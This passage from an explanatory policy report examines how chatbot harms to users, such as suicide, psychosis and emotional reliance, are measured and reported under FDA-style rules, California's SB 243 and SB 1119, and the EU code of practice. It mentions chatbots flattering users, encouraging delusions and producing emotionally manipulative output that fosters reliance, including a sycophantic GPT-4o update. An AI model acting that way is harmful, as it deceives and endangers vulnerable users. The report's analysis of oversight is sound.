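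For now, independent reviewers test the finished product from outside. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, the Common Sense Media study that rated the product an unacceptable risk, used more than 4,000 prompts before and after the teenage version launched. Some protections held, such as refusing explicit sexual role-play, but others failed and some got worse after the launch. Such a study can find failures but can't show whether OpenAI knew about and accepted them.

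### When a product may have hurt someone

Drug and device makers must report serious harms to regulators, a duty that chatbot makers mostly lack. In the United States, a device maker must tell the FDA within 30 days of learning that its product may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. A drug maker has 15 days to report a serious reaction that the drug's label doesn't mention. Neither rule requires proof that the product caused the harm, and filing a report is not an admission that it did.

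OpenAI doesn't sell ChatGPT as a treatment, so these rules don't apply to it. If they did, the Raines' lawsuit of 26 August 2025 would probably have required OpenAI to file a report within 30 days, by 25 September. The seven suits of November 2025 would have required further reports. The regulator would have received a series of reports on one product, in a standard form, without having to rely on journalists to collect the cases.

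The comparison with drug reports has limits. A doctor usually knows which drugs a patient takes but may not know that a patient talks to a chatbot all night, and OpenAI rarely learns what happened to someone who stops writing. Because ChatGPT has more than a billion users, many people who die by suicide will have used it for something unrelated. But many drug reactions also go unreported, and a drug report doesn't establish the cause either. Regulators use drug reports mainly to spot patterns worth investigating, and they could use reports about chatbots in the same way.

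OpenAI publishes a count of its referrals to law enforcement. It made more than 200 in the third quarter of 2026, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), and plans a Community Safety Report on violence prevention in early 2027. Referrals aren't incidents of harm, but the count shows that the company can report on sensitive cases without exposing anyone's conversations. It has announced nothing similar for psychosis, suicide or emotional reliance.

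### What the law now requires

California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, requires companies that run companion chatbots to maintain a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. They must publish the protocol and direct users to crisis services, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. From 1 July 2027, they must also report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. The report must give the number of crisis referrals in the previous calendar year, according to the California Legislature's *Bill Text*, so the first one should cover 2026. The office must then post the data on its website, the law firm Epstein Becker Green notes.

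A count of referrals is a poor measure of harm. It could rise because more users are in crisis, because the software detects crises better, or because it suggests a hotline sooner. OpenAI says ChatGPT gave Adam Raine more than 100 referrals. Under SB 243, those could have been added to the total, but his death would not have appeared in it. An earlier draft of the bill came closer to monitoring the harm itself. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, it would have required independent audits and counts of how often companies detected suicidal thinking and how often the chatbot raised the subject first. Neither the draft nor the law requires a count of delusions or unhealthy attachment.

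SB 243's definition depends on whether a chatbot can meet a user's social needs, which ChatGPT plainly can for some people. The law's coverage of ChatGPT was not obvious at first, and another analysis for the California Legislature contrasted general-use models such as ChatGPT with apps like Replika that companies market as companions.

The second California law, SB 1119, goes much further for children. It is named Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. Forlini (2026) reports in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* that OpenAI took part in the sometimes heated negotiations and then supported the bill. A year earlier, it had opposed state AI laws.

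From 1 July 2027, a company must carry out and document a risk assessment for minors before it releases a new or substantially modified companion chatbot in California. The assessment must summarise the results of any evaluation of each harm the law covers, according to the digest reproduced by CalMatters (2026). Companies must also undergo independent audits, and the lead auditor certifies the results under penalty of perjury. The California Senate's *A Victory for Children* says companies will be liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against several kinds of output, including excessive flattery and "emotionally manipulative outputs that tend to foster reliance". For children in California, the law therefore covers something very close to what OpenAI calls emotional reliance, and families can sue.

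The law fills several of the gaps in OpenAI's public process, but only for minors and mostly out of public view. The attorney general can obtain an audit report only for cause and must then keep it confidential. Earlier drafts would have sent every report to the attorney general and required an annual public summary from 2028, but the digest of the enacted law includes neither provision. Because the wording is "any evaluation", a company that does little testing may also have little to report. Much will also depend on what counts as a substantial modification. OpenAI considered the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 fairly subtle, and a company might decide that a similar change needed no assessment.

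The law's incident-reporting mechanism may also differ from the FDA's. In an April 2026 draft, it was a way for consumers to send complaints to the attorney general, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Under the FDA's system, drug makers must also report problems they learn of themselves.

Europe comes closest to that duty. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. It calls for developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, within 10 days of learning that their model was involved in a death and within 15 days for serious harm to someone's health. The code explicitly includes mental health, so a hospitalisation for psychosis could qualify. The reports don't have to be public, though, and it is unclear how the AI Office would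 treat a death outside Europe. The code also doesn't require a test for emotional reliance, because its category of harmful manipulation concerns large-scale influence.

### Other developers

Other companies test for parts of the same hazard. In *Protecting the well-being of our users*, published in December 2025, Anthropic reported how its Claude models responded to conversations about suicide and self-harm, and on sycophancy, including encouragement of users' delusions. This overlaps with much of OpenAI's mental-health work but addresses unhealthy attachment only indirectly. In September 2025 Google added harmful manipulation to its framework for severe risks. Like the EU code, this category covers models that could change people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale, so it would not include a lonely user who stops seeing friends.

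OpenAI was therefore unusual in giving emotional reliance its own score, and it deserves some credit for that. The companies' results can't be compared, because each company writes its own test conversations and grades them differently. Transluce's study allows a better comparison because it ran the same simulated users on several companies' models, but those users were in crisis. Emotional reliance has no common test of that size.

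Adam's Law may push more companies to develop one. Google, Meta and Amazon also took part in the talks, Forlini reports, while Anthropic secured an exemption because it doesn't allow users under 18. The law doesn't help adults who become dependent on Claude or ChatGPT.
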